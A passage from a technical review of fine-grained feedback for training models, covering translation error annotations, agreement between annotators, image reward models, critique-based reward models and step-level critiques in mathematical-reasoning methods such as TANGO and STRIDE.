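|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error or no error | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Ramos and colleagues' map | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
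| Their map, reversed and negative | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| MQM weights, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |

Only one map beat imitation. Training the model with the severity of each error, using the usual weights, gave 0.10 points more than training it only with the presence of an error. Ramos and colleagues attribute their map's success to its gradual steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because the negative version has steps of the same sizes in the opposite order and brought no gain.

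The successful map also weights severity differently from MQM. Going from a correct word to a minor error lowers the score by 4 points, and going from minor to major lowers it by only 2 more. In MQM, the same steps lower it by 1 and 4. The numbers that trained this model best are therefore a poor guide to how bad people think the errors are. The comparison covers only one model and one language pair. Under every map, chrF, a metric based on matching characters, fell by about 7 points, while most other metrics barely moved or rose. Ramos and colleagues can only guess why.

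### Training directly on human annotations

Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, trained a translation model without a reward model. Their method, Training with Annotations, uses about 28,000 German and 31,000 English translations that professionals had annotated for WMT. Other systems produced these translations, which were better on average than those of the 602-million-parameter model being trained.

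The method treats text in three ways. Words before the first error get the ordinary imitation loss, −log P. Correct words after the first error get no loss, because they follow text that the model should never have written. Each error span gets a penalty:

loss = −w × log(1 − P(span))

Here w is the severity weight (5, 1 or 0.1) and P(span) is the probability of the whole span, found by multiplying the probabilities of its words. Suppose the model gives "at" a probability of 0.6 after "Take", and "least" a probability of 0.9 after "at". The span then has a probability of 0.54 and a loss of 5 × 0.78 = 3.9. If training lowers the probability of "least" to 0.1 and leaves that of "at" unchanged, the span's probability falls to 0.06 and the loss to 0.3. The model can therefore keep "at", which it needs for "at most", although the annotator marked both words.

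An ablation added these parts one at a time. The scores are from MetricX, an automatic metric where lower is better.

| Training | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| Imitate whole translations | 3.57 | 4.25 |
| Skip the error spans | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Penalize the error spans | 3.33 | 4.09 |
| Also ignore correct words after the first error | 2.94 | 4.09 |

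For German, about three fifths of the improvement over plain imitation came from the last step, which requires only the position of the first error. For Chinese to English, that step made no difference. The method uses an error's category only to give punctuation errors a low weight. Every version tested in the ablation uses the severity weights, so the ablation doesn't show whether they helped.

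Zhang and colleagues also reduced the same annotations to preferences by pairing translations with different MQM totals, then trained on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization. For German, this scored 3.79 on MetricX, worse than imitation. For Chinese to English, it was level with the new method on MetricX (4.07) but did far worse on COMET (0.113 against the new method's 0.277). Losing the error spans may explain part of this, but most of the training translations were also better than the model's own, which favours methods that imitate them.

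A stronger baseline learned to imitate only the error-free translations and human references. It scored 2.95 for German and 4.00 for English, while the new method, given the same references, scored 2.88 and 3.97. Span annotations thus added little beyond a pass/fail label for each translation, although the German difference was statistically significant. All these results come from automatic metrics, and MetricX's developers had tuned it on the same WMT annotations.

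Later work keeps the spans and severities. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a model marks errors and the default MQM weights are used to convert the marks into word-level rewards. The advantages computed from these rewards are added to those from whole-text scores. Because the system combines several rewards, one can't tell from its overall quality how much the marked errors contributed.

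*Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model that evaluates translations. Part of the reward is for naming the right error types, with partial credit if the model's list overlaps with the human one. This should help the evaluator explain errors, but it doesn't train a translation model to avoid them.

### How far annotators agree

All these methods assume that the marks are right. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) tested this with WMT data from 2023, in which professionals had annotated the same German and English translations in three independent rounds. It measured agreement by F1, which runs from 0 to 1. If two annotators mark ten errors each and five match, F1 is 0.5.

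In the first row of the table, two spans match if they share at least one character. The other rows also require the same severity or category. The last column compares Gemini 2.5 Flash with the human annotators.

| What has to match | Between humans | Gemini and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Major severity | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Minor severity | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 |
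| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Terminology wrong for the context | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Currency format | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Inconsistent terminology | 0.01 | 0.00 |

About half the errors that one professional marked had no match in another's annotations, even by this lenient standard. Agreement on categories was lower, and close to zero for several rare ones. Agreement on a category can be low because annotators marked different passages or because they labeled the same passage differently, and these figures don't separate the two causes. Most of the texts were long and fairly well translated, so annotators could disagree about what counts as an error at all.

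Some of the disagreement reflects annotators' stable habits. In the 2021 data, one of the six German annotators found a third fewer accuracy errors than average but used the label "awkward style" more than most. Another hardly used that label.

Annotators still often disagree when the task is simplified. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) notes that WMT's main competition has replaced MQM with Error Span Annotation, in which annotators mark error spans and severities but not categories, then give a score themselves. Almaghout and colleagues found an F1 of 0.45 between humans on such data from 2025. This is no sign of a large improvement in agreement, though the texts and languages were different, so it doesn't show that dropping the categories made agreement worse.

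### Whether models judge severity as people do

Gemini matched the major errors people marked almost as well as people matched each other's, but was about half as good at minor ones. The other three models did even worse on minor errors. Almaghout and colleagues point out that minor errors increasingly determine which of two good systems is better. On the 2025 data, all four models were clearly behind people on both major and minor errors.

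Human annotators and models differed most in severity on Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations in that part of the data were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The annotators gave these a score of zero, as instructed, and agreed with each other almost perfectly. The models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right.

Newer models may do better, since none of the four was a leading model when the study appeared. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, compared several models with professional annotations of 225 translated test questions in nine languages. GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.55 under a stricter rule about overlap, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.15. Each language had only one annotator, so it is unknown how well a second professional would have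 scored.

The largest version of xCOMET reached 0.28 in the same test. Ramos and colleagues used a smaller version as their reward model, so their word-level rewards were probably quite noisy. Their gains suggest that training can still help when many error marks are misplaced.

*Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models found more of the real errors when the prompt described more MQM subcategories, but also marked correct text as wrong more often. Choosing a list of error types to suit each translation improved accuracy. Such lists may influence people too, as the priming effect in Hosking and colleagues' study suggests.

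### Training on labels that annotators dispute

Disputes about category hardly affect an MQM score. If one annotator calls "alcohols" a grammar error and another calls it awkward style, it adds 1 penalty point either way. Disputes about severity affect the score much more. If two annotators call "at least" a major error and a third calls it minor, their totals are 6.1, 6.1 and 2.1, and the average falls to 4.8. Both kinds of dispute would affect a reward that weighted each category differently. For a category such as inconsistent terminology, where F1 was 0.01, the policy would mostly learn which annotator had marked the text.

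More annotations would average out the disagreements if they were random, but annotators' habits average out only when many annotators share the work. A reward model trained on one person's labels would also learn that person's preference for the label "awkward style".

Broader categories are an obvious remedy for low agreement. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* has models annotate with only the top-level MQM categories and omission. Agreement was much higher for the three broad types in Fine-Grained RLHF, although Wu and colleagues measured it as the percentage of matching labels rather than F1, and their annotators had an easier task. Broad categories also lose some of the detail that made typed labels attractive.

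Better procedures can improve the labels without merging them. Almaghout and colleagues cite a study in which annotators agreed more about error spans when they marked two translations of the same text side by side. Comparison can therefore help people find errors as well as choose between answers. They also cite evidence that people who revise an earlier set of marks catch errors that the first annotator missed, but revisers may also accept bad marks. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) tested for this by inserting false major errors, with random categories, among the genuine ones.

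Besides agreement, error labels can be tested by whether the errors they mark have consequences. Thellmann and colleagues did this by giving language models the same test questions in English and in translation. In one French item, the answer "Wrong" had become "Faux", which turned a moral judgement into a factual one, and a model that had answered the English version correctly failed the French one. After controlling for whether a model could answer in English and for flaws in the original, translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points. This held whichever language model had marked the errors, including those that agreed poorly with the professionals. The analysis considered only whether a question contained a translation error, so it supports using the marks as signs that a question was damaged in translation, but it does not test whether the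 category labels are accurate.

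## An image-generation test in which overall ratings beat detailed ones

The main result against detailed labels comes from image generation. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for images on either overall ratings or labels for separate attributes. The overall ratings produced the better reward model, although the researchers had expected the detailed labels to help, especially with few training examples.

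### One rating or twelve attributes

The images and ratings came from *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2024). DALL-E and Stable Diffusion generated about 5,000 images from over 1,300 prompts. Nine people rated each image from 1 to 4 on how well it would serve a particular purpose (a phone background, a T-shirt or a presentation slide). Collins and colleagues averaged each image's ratings and converted the average into a label of good or bad.

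The detailed labels covered twelve attributes. Eight concerned image quality: whether the image was distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing or funny. The other four concerned how well the image matched the prompt's objects, their properties, actions and relations. For "green dog to the left of the river", separate labels would record whether there was a dog, whether it was green and whether it was on the left. The labels came from software rather than people. Google's PaLI, a model that answers questions about images, labelled the eight qualities, and a system called VQ² wrote and answered questions about the prompt.

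The overall-rating model was a small neural network that predicted "good" or "bad" directly from numerical representations of the image and prompt. The detailed model had two stages. A similar network first predicted the probability of each attribute, a₁ to a₁₂, and a logistic regression then combined them:

P(good) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(b + w₁a₁ + … + w₁₂a₁₂))]

The weights w and the constant b came from the same human ratings, much as a regression can recover the weights behind many pairwise choices. Collins and colleagues measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen good image above a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

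### Accuracy per image and per label

With the same number of training images, the overall-rating model predicted people's ratings of new images better than any of the detailed models. None predicted them well, since the paper plots all the scores on an axis from 0.54 to 0.70. Among the detailed models, those with all twelve attributes did better than those with only the eight quality attributes, and the regression put most of its weight on how well the image matched the prompt.

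The gap was wider for a given annotation budget. Collins and colleagues assumed that every label costs the same, so twelve attributes would cost twelve times as much as one rating. Their own timings suggest that this is too pessimistic. In a later human study, an overall judgement took 52.7 seconds on average, while the eight quality judgements took between 12.8 and 56.1 seconds each and 186.4 seconds in total. Eight detailed labels therefore took about 3.5 times as long as one overall judgement. If people also gave the overall ratings that the second stage needs, the total would be about 4.5 times as long. (These timings are for choosing between two images, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of labelling one.)

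Cheaper labels would not have changed the result, though. The models trained on detailed ratings still did worse when compared by number of images, a measure that leaves out the cost of the extra labels.

### Human judgements of newly generated images

A reward model also has to work on images from the generator it is meant to improve. Training a generator with each reward model would have been expensive, so Collins and colleagues generated new images and scored them with both reward models. They selected 194 pairs in which the overall-rating model scored one image higher and the twelve-attribute model scored the other higher. Three people judged each pair on each question.

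| Question | Overall-rating model's choice | Detailed model's choice | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | 25.6% | 24.9% | 49.5% |
| Which is more distorted? | 36.9% | 31.8% | 31.3% |
| Which is brighter? | 30.2% | 26.1% | 43.6% |
| Which is more visually compelling? | 20.6% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| Which is more photorealistic? | 31.1% | 31.4% | 37.5% |
| Which is funnier? | 0.5% | 0.9% | 98.6% |

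With 582 votes on each question, the difference in overall preference is about four votes, so the advantage of overall ratings disappeared on new images. Collins and colleagues see strong signals only for distortion and brightness, but even the gap for distortion is about 30 votes and could be due to chance. The high rates of "unsure" are more informative, because they show that asking people to compare these images for humour would have produced almost no useful data.

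### Detailed labels for a known rule

Nobody knew which attributes had influenced the human ratings, so Collins and colleagues ran a second experiment with an artificial target. They used a decision tree to classify each image as good or bad, based on PaLI's labels for whether it was photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic. The reward models had to learn to predict this classification from the images.

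This time, the detailed model did better than one trained only on the verdicts, provided it had labels for the three attributes in the tree. Adding the other quality attributes made little difference. When the model had labels for only those other attributes, its accuracy fell sharply, although some served as partial substitutes in the regression, such as "captivating" for "visually compelling".

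The right labels help because they show which checks an image failed. If an image had to pass all three checks, a verdict of "bad" would fit seven of the eight possible combinations of attributes, so a model trained on verdicts would have to work out the failed checks from many examples. But this was close to a best case for detailed labels, because the labels used to train the model also defined the target.

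### What could explain the negative result

The first experiment compared two model designs as well as two kinds of feedback. The detailed model predicted its attributes from the same representations that the overall-rating model used, so the attributes could make the pattern easier to learn but could not add information about a new image. The regression then received only twelve numbers, so it could not use anything else that people liked or disliked, such as the composition. A fairer design might predict the attributes and the overall rating together, so that the model could learn from the detail without being restricted to it.

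The image representations may also have favoured overall ratings, because they came from a model built to predict how attractive people find an image. The detailed labels may have been wrong too. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that PaLI and VQ² may not judge the attributes as people do, and they left collecting human labels to later work.

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a similar two-stage design with human labels. Trained annotators answered 61 yes/no questions about images and 64 about videos, and agreed with each other about 89% of the time. The researchers trained a model to answer the questions, then weighted each question using logistic regression on pairs of images or videos. The table shows how often the resulting reward model matched people's choices, excluding ties.

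| Test | VisionReward | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Images, HPDv2 | 81.7% | 83.5% |
| Images, MonetBench | 59.5% | 57.6% |
| Videos of up to 2 seconds, GenAI-Bench | 74.4% | 75.4% |
| Videos of 6 seconds, MonetBench | 72.1% | 62.5% |

With human labels, a weighted sum of attributes can roughly match direct models on images. VisionReward's large lead on longer videos is harder to interpret, because the best other model was designed for still images and VisionReward had learned its weights from videos made by the same three generators as the test videos. Xu and colleagues also report that accuracy rose with the number of questions, whereas extra attributes hardly helped in the decision-tree experiment. People's preferences presumably depend on more than three things. These results don't isolate the effect of detailed labels, because the other models had different training data.

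### The choice of target

Even with better labels, the test would favour a model trained directly on overall ratings, because it measures how well models predict those ratings. Suppose the raters in the leaflet example never check the year. A reward model that correctly penalises false years will mispredict their choice, and lose accuracy on the test, whenever the better-written leaflet contains the false year.

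Averaging the ratings makes the target even less meaningful. Dutta and colleagues asked about three purposes because people may want different things for each. Someone might want realistic owls on a slide but not on a T-shirt, so an average over both is a poor measure of their preference for realism. Collins and colleagues accept that such averages may be the wrong target for a reward model.

Collins and colleagues' result still matters despite this objection. Papers supporting detailed feedback, including Fine-Grained RLHF, have presented it as a way to get better rewards in general, and Collins and colleagues found no such benefit. But their reward models combined all the attributes to predict satisfaction, and neither aimed to reduce distortion or any other single fault. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether naming an error helps a generator avoid it.

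VisionReward's results on training a generator are more relevant to that question. With ordinary preference training on pairs chosen by total score, a video generator's total rose from 4.303 to 4.515, but its prompt-following score fell from 1.733 to 1.697. When Xu and colleagues kept only pairs in which the winner was at least as good on every dimension, the total rose to 4.573 and the prompt-following score to 1.766. VisionReward supplied these scores as well as the training pairs, so they may overstate the improvement. Applying this rule doesn't require deciding how many minor faults equal a serious one. It would discard a pair of leaflets in which one has a false year and the other lacks a warning, because each is worse than the other on one count.

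Detailed labels also have uses that an overall rating cannot serve. *Rich Human Feedback for Text to Image Generation* (Liang, 2024) describes 18,000 images on which people marked the faulty regions and the prompt words that the image misrepresented. A model trained to predict these marks can identify the regions for an image generator to repaint.

### Writing a critique before scoring

Detail can also come from the reward model instead of the annotators. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Critic-RM, which writes a critique of an answer and then scores the answer and critique together. It learns from ordinary preference pairs. Llama 3.1 70B first writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10, and a filter keeps a pair only if the answer that annotators preferred has the higher average score. The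 model then either summarises its critiques or ranks them and keeps the best two. Training focuses on writing critiques at first, then shifts to the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known better answers. The standard reward model used the same preference data.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
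| Standard | 98.3% | 74.5% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 98.0% | 77.0% | 88.9% | 94.5% | 89.6% |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 97.5% | 79.6% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 90.5% |

Yu and colleagues report relative gains of 3.7% to 7.3% across two comparisons. Against the standard reward model, the gains are 3.7% and 4.7%, or 3.2 and 4.1 percentage points. The highest figures come from a comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model acting as a judge without this training, which scored 84.1%. Well over half of the improvement on the standard reward model came from safety, where a judge often has to decide whether a model should have refused a request. Reasoning, where miscalculations would matter most, improved by only 0.9 to 2.6 points.

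The quality of the critiques seems to matter more than their presence. Two earlier methods that use critiques scored 87.3% and 87.6% when Yu and colleagues retrained them on the same preferences, about a point above the standard model. Critic-RM also did worse without the filter. The filter removes doubtful preference pairs as well as bad critiques, so some of its benefit may come from cleaner data, unless the standard model had the same filtered pairs.

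The gains carried over to other datasets, but not evenly. On preferences from QA-Feedback, the dataset built for Fine-Grained RLHF, accuracy rose only from 58.3% to a little over 60%. Yu and colleagues also report that Critic-RM beat the standard reward model with just 10% of the labelled data, the kind of advantage Collins and colleagues had expected from detailed labels.

No one labelled specific errors for Critic-RM, so its results suggest that a standard reward model misses some of the information in plain preferences. The method depends on a model that can already recognise faults and on preferences that are mostly right. Suppose an annotator prefers a leaflet because they did not notice that it gives the wrong year. If the model's critiques catch the error and give that leaflet the lower score, the filter discards the pair. This can keep Critic-RM from learning some of the annotators'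 mistakes, but it also removes the critiques that would have corrected them.

### Judging criteria separately or side by side

In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) tested whether explicit criteria help a model predict which of two programs people prefer. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, received the request, both programs and any available output or screenshots, and had to choose one program or call a tie. The test used 3,785 pairs from BigCodeReward, a dataset of human preferences about code.

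| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One overall comparison | 60.4% |
| Each program scored separately on generated criteria | 47.5–55.0% |
| Programs compared on each criterion | 61.8% |
| One overall comparison, with guidance on human preferences | 64.4% |
| Full CriterAlign system | 66.3% |

The methods in the second row scored each program yes or no on each criterion, and most then took a weighted sum of the answers. If both programs draw a readable chart, both get a yes, even if one chart is much clearer. Comparing the programs on each criterion preserves that difference. Replacing the weighted sum with a final judgement by the model did not solve the problem, so the useful information was probably lost before the answers were added up.

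When a criterion ends in a tie, the full system splits it into narrower ones. It also repeats each comparison with the programs in the opposite order and drops any verdict that changes. This removed about a third of the verdicts, because the judge had favoured whichever program came first. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared people's votes with the judge's on a separate fifth of the data and wrote guidance on what people value.

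Most of the improvement came from this guidance, which raised the accuracy of the single overall comparison by 4 points. Adding criteria raised accuracy by about 2 points, with or without the guidance. Telling the judge what people cared about therefore improved its predictions of their preferences more than dividing the judgement into parts did.

Rubric rewards also score each answer separately, yet they improved results on HealthBench. The target may again explain the difference. Separate scores resemble HealthBench's own rubric grades, much as the three attributes matched the target in the decision-tree experiment. BigCodeReward records one overall choice between two programs. That choice depends on comparing them, and a yes or no for each program discards the comparison.

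Li and colleagues illustrate their method with two programs meant to draw Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell turns on or off according to its own state and that of its two neighbours. The single judge preferred program A because it was simpler. CriterAlign preferred program B, which Li and colleagues attribute to B's colours, consistent treatment of the edges and fixed-width layout. On one criterion, CriterAlign favoured B for having settings that users can adjust while the program runs, although neither program has any.

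Program A has a much more serious fault. Its code, as printed in the paper, gets three of the eight possible combinations of neighbours wrong, so it would draw a single mark moving diagonally across the screen. None of the five criterion verdicts the paper lists identifies this error, although one concerns applying the rule consistently. A test of accuracy would count the verdict for B as a success. But someone revising program A with those criteria as feedback would add colour and fix the edges, and the program would still draw the wrong pattern.

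## Stepwise critiques in place of step scores: the STRIDE experiment

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit claim that numerical scores lose the type of an error. In *STRIDE*, a paper on mathematical reasoning, they argue that scoring each step of a solution creates an "information bottleneck", because very different mistakes can get the same score. They support this with an algebra example and a bound from information theory, then train a model with written critiques of its steps instead of scores.

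### Two algebra mistakes with one score

The example task is to solve 2x + 5 = 13, whose solution is x = 4. One attempt adds 5 to the right side instead of subtracting it, which results in 2x = 13 + 5. Another gives x = 3 with no working.

| Step | Score | Critique, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 2x = 13 + 5 | 0.2 | The 5 has the wrong sign after moving across |
| x = 3 | 0.2 | The steps between the equation and the result are missing |

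Zhang and colleagues classify the first mistake as an arithmetic error and the second as a logical leap. Both mistakes get low scores, and the model can't learn from either score which habit to change.

The 0.2 is hypothetical, and the paper doesn't measure how often real reward models give different errors the same score. A real reward model might give one step 0.2 and the other 0.4. The example describes TANGO, the earlier system that STRIDE tries to improve on, more fairly. In TANGO, which Zha, Gao and colleagues (2025) present in *RL Tango*, every wrong step in a solution gets the same negative score, so two different mistakes at the same step get the same score by design.

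Critiques merge different errors too. The complaint about missing steps would apply equally to x = 3, x = 7 and the correct x = 4. (A longer version elsewhere in the paper adds that 3 is the wrong number.) The complaint also doesn't identify the cause of an error. A model that wrote x = 3 may have calculated 13 − 5 as 6 and halved it, so the missing steps would hide an arithmetic error. A critique keeps more distinctions than a score, but it helps only if it keeps the ones the model needs.

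### How many bits a reward can carry

The bound is:

I(R;Z) ≤ H(R)

R is the reward and Z is the correct reasoning that the model ought to have followed. I(R;Z), their mutual information, measures how much the reward reduces uncertainty about that reasoning. H(R) is the entropy of the reward, or how unpredictable it is. For a pass/fail reward with a probability p of passing:

H(R) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

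This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is 0.5. It falls to 0.47 bits when the model passes 10% of the time, 0.08 bits at 1%, and zero if the model always fails.

Zhang and colleagues derive the bound from rate-distortion theory, but it follows from the definition of mutual information and holds for any message, including a critique. A critique can't contain more information about the correct reasoning than its entropy allows. That limit is much higher than for a pass/fail reward because text can vary in so many ways, but most of the variation may be in the wording. A fluent critique of the wrong step could have high entropy and contain nothing useful. The bound therefore limits what a pass/fail reward can contribute, but it doesn't show that a critique contributes more.

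The limit of one bit also applies only to a single pass/fail result. A score with eleven equally likely values, from 0 to 10, can carry almost 3.5 bits. If each step gets its own score, the scores for a five-step solution can carry at least five bits, one per step, and show where the errors are. A sequence of step scores has as many dimensions as the solution has steps, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as one-dimensional.

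STRIDE's training set has 455,000 problems, and training samples five answers per problem. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) puts the useful information from k answers at k × H(R), or at most k bits for pass/fail rewards. Five answers therefore give at most five bits per problem with such rewards.

That paper also gives a reason to doubt that more bits are always better. Rewards carry little information, but nearly all of it concerns success, so training can easily separate it from noise. Worked solutions carry far more, but only a fraction of it affects whether the answer is right. The paper suggests this puts imitation at a disadvantage when training can change only a few of a model's parameters. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), in which models train on error messages, still describes outcome rewards as an information bottleneck, as STRIDE does.

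In principle, one number could encode the type of error. A designer could assign 0.21 to arithmetic errors and 0.22 to logical leaps, and anyone who knew this key could read the type from the score. GRPO doesn't use such a key. Suppose a group of three answers contains a correct one with a reward of 1, an arithmetic error with 0.21 and a leap with 0.22. The mean is 0.477 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the advantages in the original version of GRPO are +1.41, −0.72 and −0.69. The update makes both mistakes less likely by nearly the same amount and treats the leap as very slightly better. The better argument against scalar rewards is therefore about how training uses a number, more than about how much information the number can hold.

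### Guessing a four-digit code

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) calculate how much an agent could gain from richer feedback. The agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives feedback in words, but never sees the action's reward. It has a set of hypotheses about the task, each of which implies a reward for every action, and it uses the feedback to rule hypotheses out.

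The theory makes three assumptions:

- The true hypothesis is in the set, and the agent can work out the rewards that each hypothesis implies.
- The agent can check whether a piece of feedback is consistent with a hypothesis.
- The feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other.

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. An agent that guesses heads and hears "match" can rule out 0 but not 0.1 or 0.5.

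Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a task by its "transfer eluder dimension", the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after feedback on the earlier ones. A reward counts as uncertain if two hypotheses both fit the earlier feedback closely but disagree about that reward by more than a chosen tolerance. If the dimension is small, feedback on a few actions settles the rewards of all the others.

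They apply this to a solution with L steps and S possible choices for each step, where the reward is 1 only if every step is right. A four-digit code is a simple case, with L = 4 and S = 10. The last column of the table gives the most guesses a careful guesser could need, including the correct one.

| Feedback after a wrong guess | Difficulty grows with | Four-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | S to the power L | 10,000 |
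| Position of the first wrong digit | S × L | 37 |
| Correct digit for that position | L | 5 |
| The whole code | Constant | 2 |

Suppose the code is 7305 and the guesser starts at 0000. If each reply gives the first wrong position, the guesser raises the first digit until the reply changes to "position 2", which happens at 7000. Three more guesses lead to 7300. The third digit is already right, so the reply is "position 4", and five more guesses lead to 7305. That makes 16 guesses, counting 0000. Someone who counts up from 0000 and hears only "wrong" needs 7,306 guesses.

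The formula S × L gives 40 for the second row. The true maximum is slightly lower because after nine wrong digits in one position, the tenth must be right. Each extra digit in the code multiplies the first row by 10 but adds only 9 guesses to the second, so a ten-digit code could take ten billion guesses with the first row's feedback and 91 with the second's. This is the exponential saving that Xu and colleagues prove for some environments.

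A first guess at the four-digit code is right once in 10,000 times, so a pass/fail reply to it carries about 0.0015 bits on average. The position of the first wrong digit carries about 0.52 bits, some 350 times as much but still within the one-bit limit for a pass/fail reward. Pass/fail feedback carries so little here because success is rare, and it would carry much more on a task that the guesser got right half the time.

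The large saving in the second row comes from knowing where the error is. The reply doesn't identify the kind of mistake the guesser made, and it doesn't need words. A scalar reward could supply the same information by giving a quarter of a point for each correct digit before the first wrong one, and TANGO's step scores also identify the first wrong step. Only the third and fourth rows add more information, by giving the correction.

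Naming the type of error could help if the name ruled out alternatives. If the guesser also learnt whether the first wrong digit was too high or too low, they could halve the remaining options with each guess and would need at most 13 guesses. A label such as "copying error" would not rule out any options. Xu and colleagues do not analyse either kind of label in this example.

These figures apply only loosely to training a language model. The guesser never repeats a failed guess, whereas GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer fails. But a trained model's first attempt is usually far better than a random code, and a mathematical problem often has many correct solutions. Feedback about the code is also always accurate, while a model's critiques can be wrong.

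### The HELiX algorithm

Xu and colleagues turn the theory into an algorithm called HELiX, which keeps every hypothesis that still fits the feedback. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis predicts. Either the prediction is right and the reward is high, or the feedback helps eliminate a hypothesis.

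They prove that the total reward HELiX loses over T attempts, compared with always taking the best action, grows no faster than about:

T^(3/4) × √(transfer eluder dimension)

If we ignore logarithmic factors, including one for the size of the hypothesis set, the bound on the average loss per attempt halves when the number of attempts rises sixteenfold. They also prove that, by their measure, learning from feedback is no harder than learning from rewards, provided the feedback can distinguish any two hypotheses that imply different rewards.

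The dimension can overstate how hard a task is. If the first reply reveals the best action but not the rewards of the others, the dimension may be infinite, even though the agent can get every later attempt right. HELiX handles this case because it stops exploring once all its hypotheses have the same best action.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Battleship and Minesweeper with up to 20 turns per game. At each turn, it wrote several hypotheses, proposed an action for each, and scored every action under every hypothesis. This earned more reward than writing one line of reasoning and acting on it, but used about four times as many tokens. In ten Battleship games the researchers checked by hand, the set of hypotheses was consistent with the truth at about 96% of steps.

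All versions of the player received the same feedback in words, so the games can be used to compare ways of exploring but not to judge whether words are better than rewards. The model's weights also never changed, so testing whether critiques improve training requires an experiment that trains a model with them.

### How TANGO turns critiques into scores

TANGO trains two models together. A generator writes a solution in marked steps, and a verifier comments on each step, judges it correct or incorrect, and gives an overall verdict. TANGO then discards the comments and keeps the judgements. In a solution with K steps, each correct step gets a score of 1/K and each incorrect one −1/K. If a five-step solution goes wrong at the fourth step and never recovers, its scores are +0.2, +0.2, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.2.

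TANGO standardises these scores across all the answers to the same problem. The step advantage of a word is the sum of the standardised scores for its own step and all later ones, which TANGO combines with the ordinary GRPO advantage for the final answer:

advantage = (1 − α) × outcome advantage + α × step advantage

With GRPO, α starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.001. The step scores therefore affect training mostly at the beginning and are less likely to reward solutions that only look right to the verifier.

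The verifier earns a reward when its overall verdict matches the result of checking the final answer, plus a smaller reward for following the required format. It is given no step labels, but Zha and colleagues expected it to learn to judge steps as a by-product, and to some extent it did. The trained verifier still misjudged many solutions on ProcessBench, a set of solutions with annotated errors, but it scored 43.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 32.6 for an instruction-tuned model of the same size and family.

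Although TANGO reduces each critique to a plus or a minus, the step scores still appear to have helped. After 200 training steps, the generator averaged 46.1% on five sets of competition mathematics problems, while the same model trained with GRPO alone averaged 37.0%.

### Critiques and restarts

STRIDE trains its verifier in much the same way but shows the comments to the generator. Training runs in cycles of 13 steps. Nine steps train the generator with ordinary GRPO and three train the verifier. In the last step, called guided trajectory redirection, the generator retries problems it failed in every attempt, if the verifier also recognised the failure.

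The verifier's comments identify the first wrong step. The generator then restarts from that step and from each earlier one, so an error at step 4 gives four restarts. Each restart keeps the steps before it, along with the verifier's comments on them. Only the restart at the first wrong step includes the critique of the error and an instruction to correct it; the others have an instruction to continue instead.

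In one example, the generator has to solve 2²ˣ − 5(2ˣ) + 4 = 0. It substitutes u for 2ˣ, which gives u² − 5u + 4 = 0, then factors this incorrectly as (u − 4)(u + 1). The critique points out the sign error and gives the correct factors, (u − 4)(u − 1), which the generator uses to find the solutions x = 2 and x = 0. When the generator instead restarts from the first step, it factors the original equation directly and reaches the same solutions. Zhang and colleagues call this a structurally different strategy, though the factoring is the same and only the substitution is skipped.

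Another example shows the value of earlier restarts more clearly. The generator expands (x − 1)² + (x + 3)² = 20 at step 1, then simplifies √24 to 2√5 instead of 2√6 at step 3. Restarting at step 3 fixes the error but keeps the cumbersome method that made it likely. When the generator restarts from step 1, it sets m = x + 1, which turns the equation into 2m² + 8 = 20 and leads quickly to m = ±√6.

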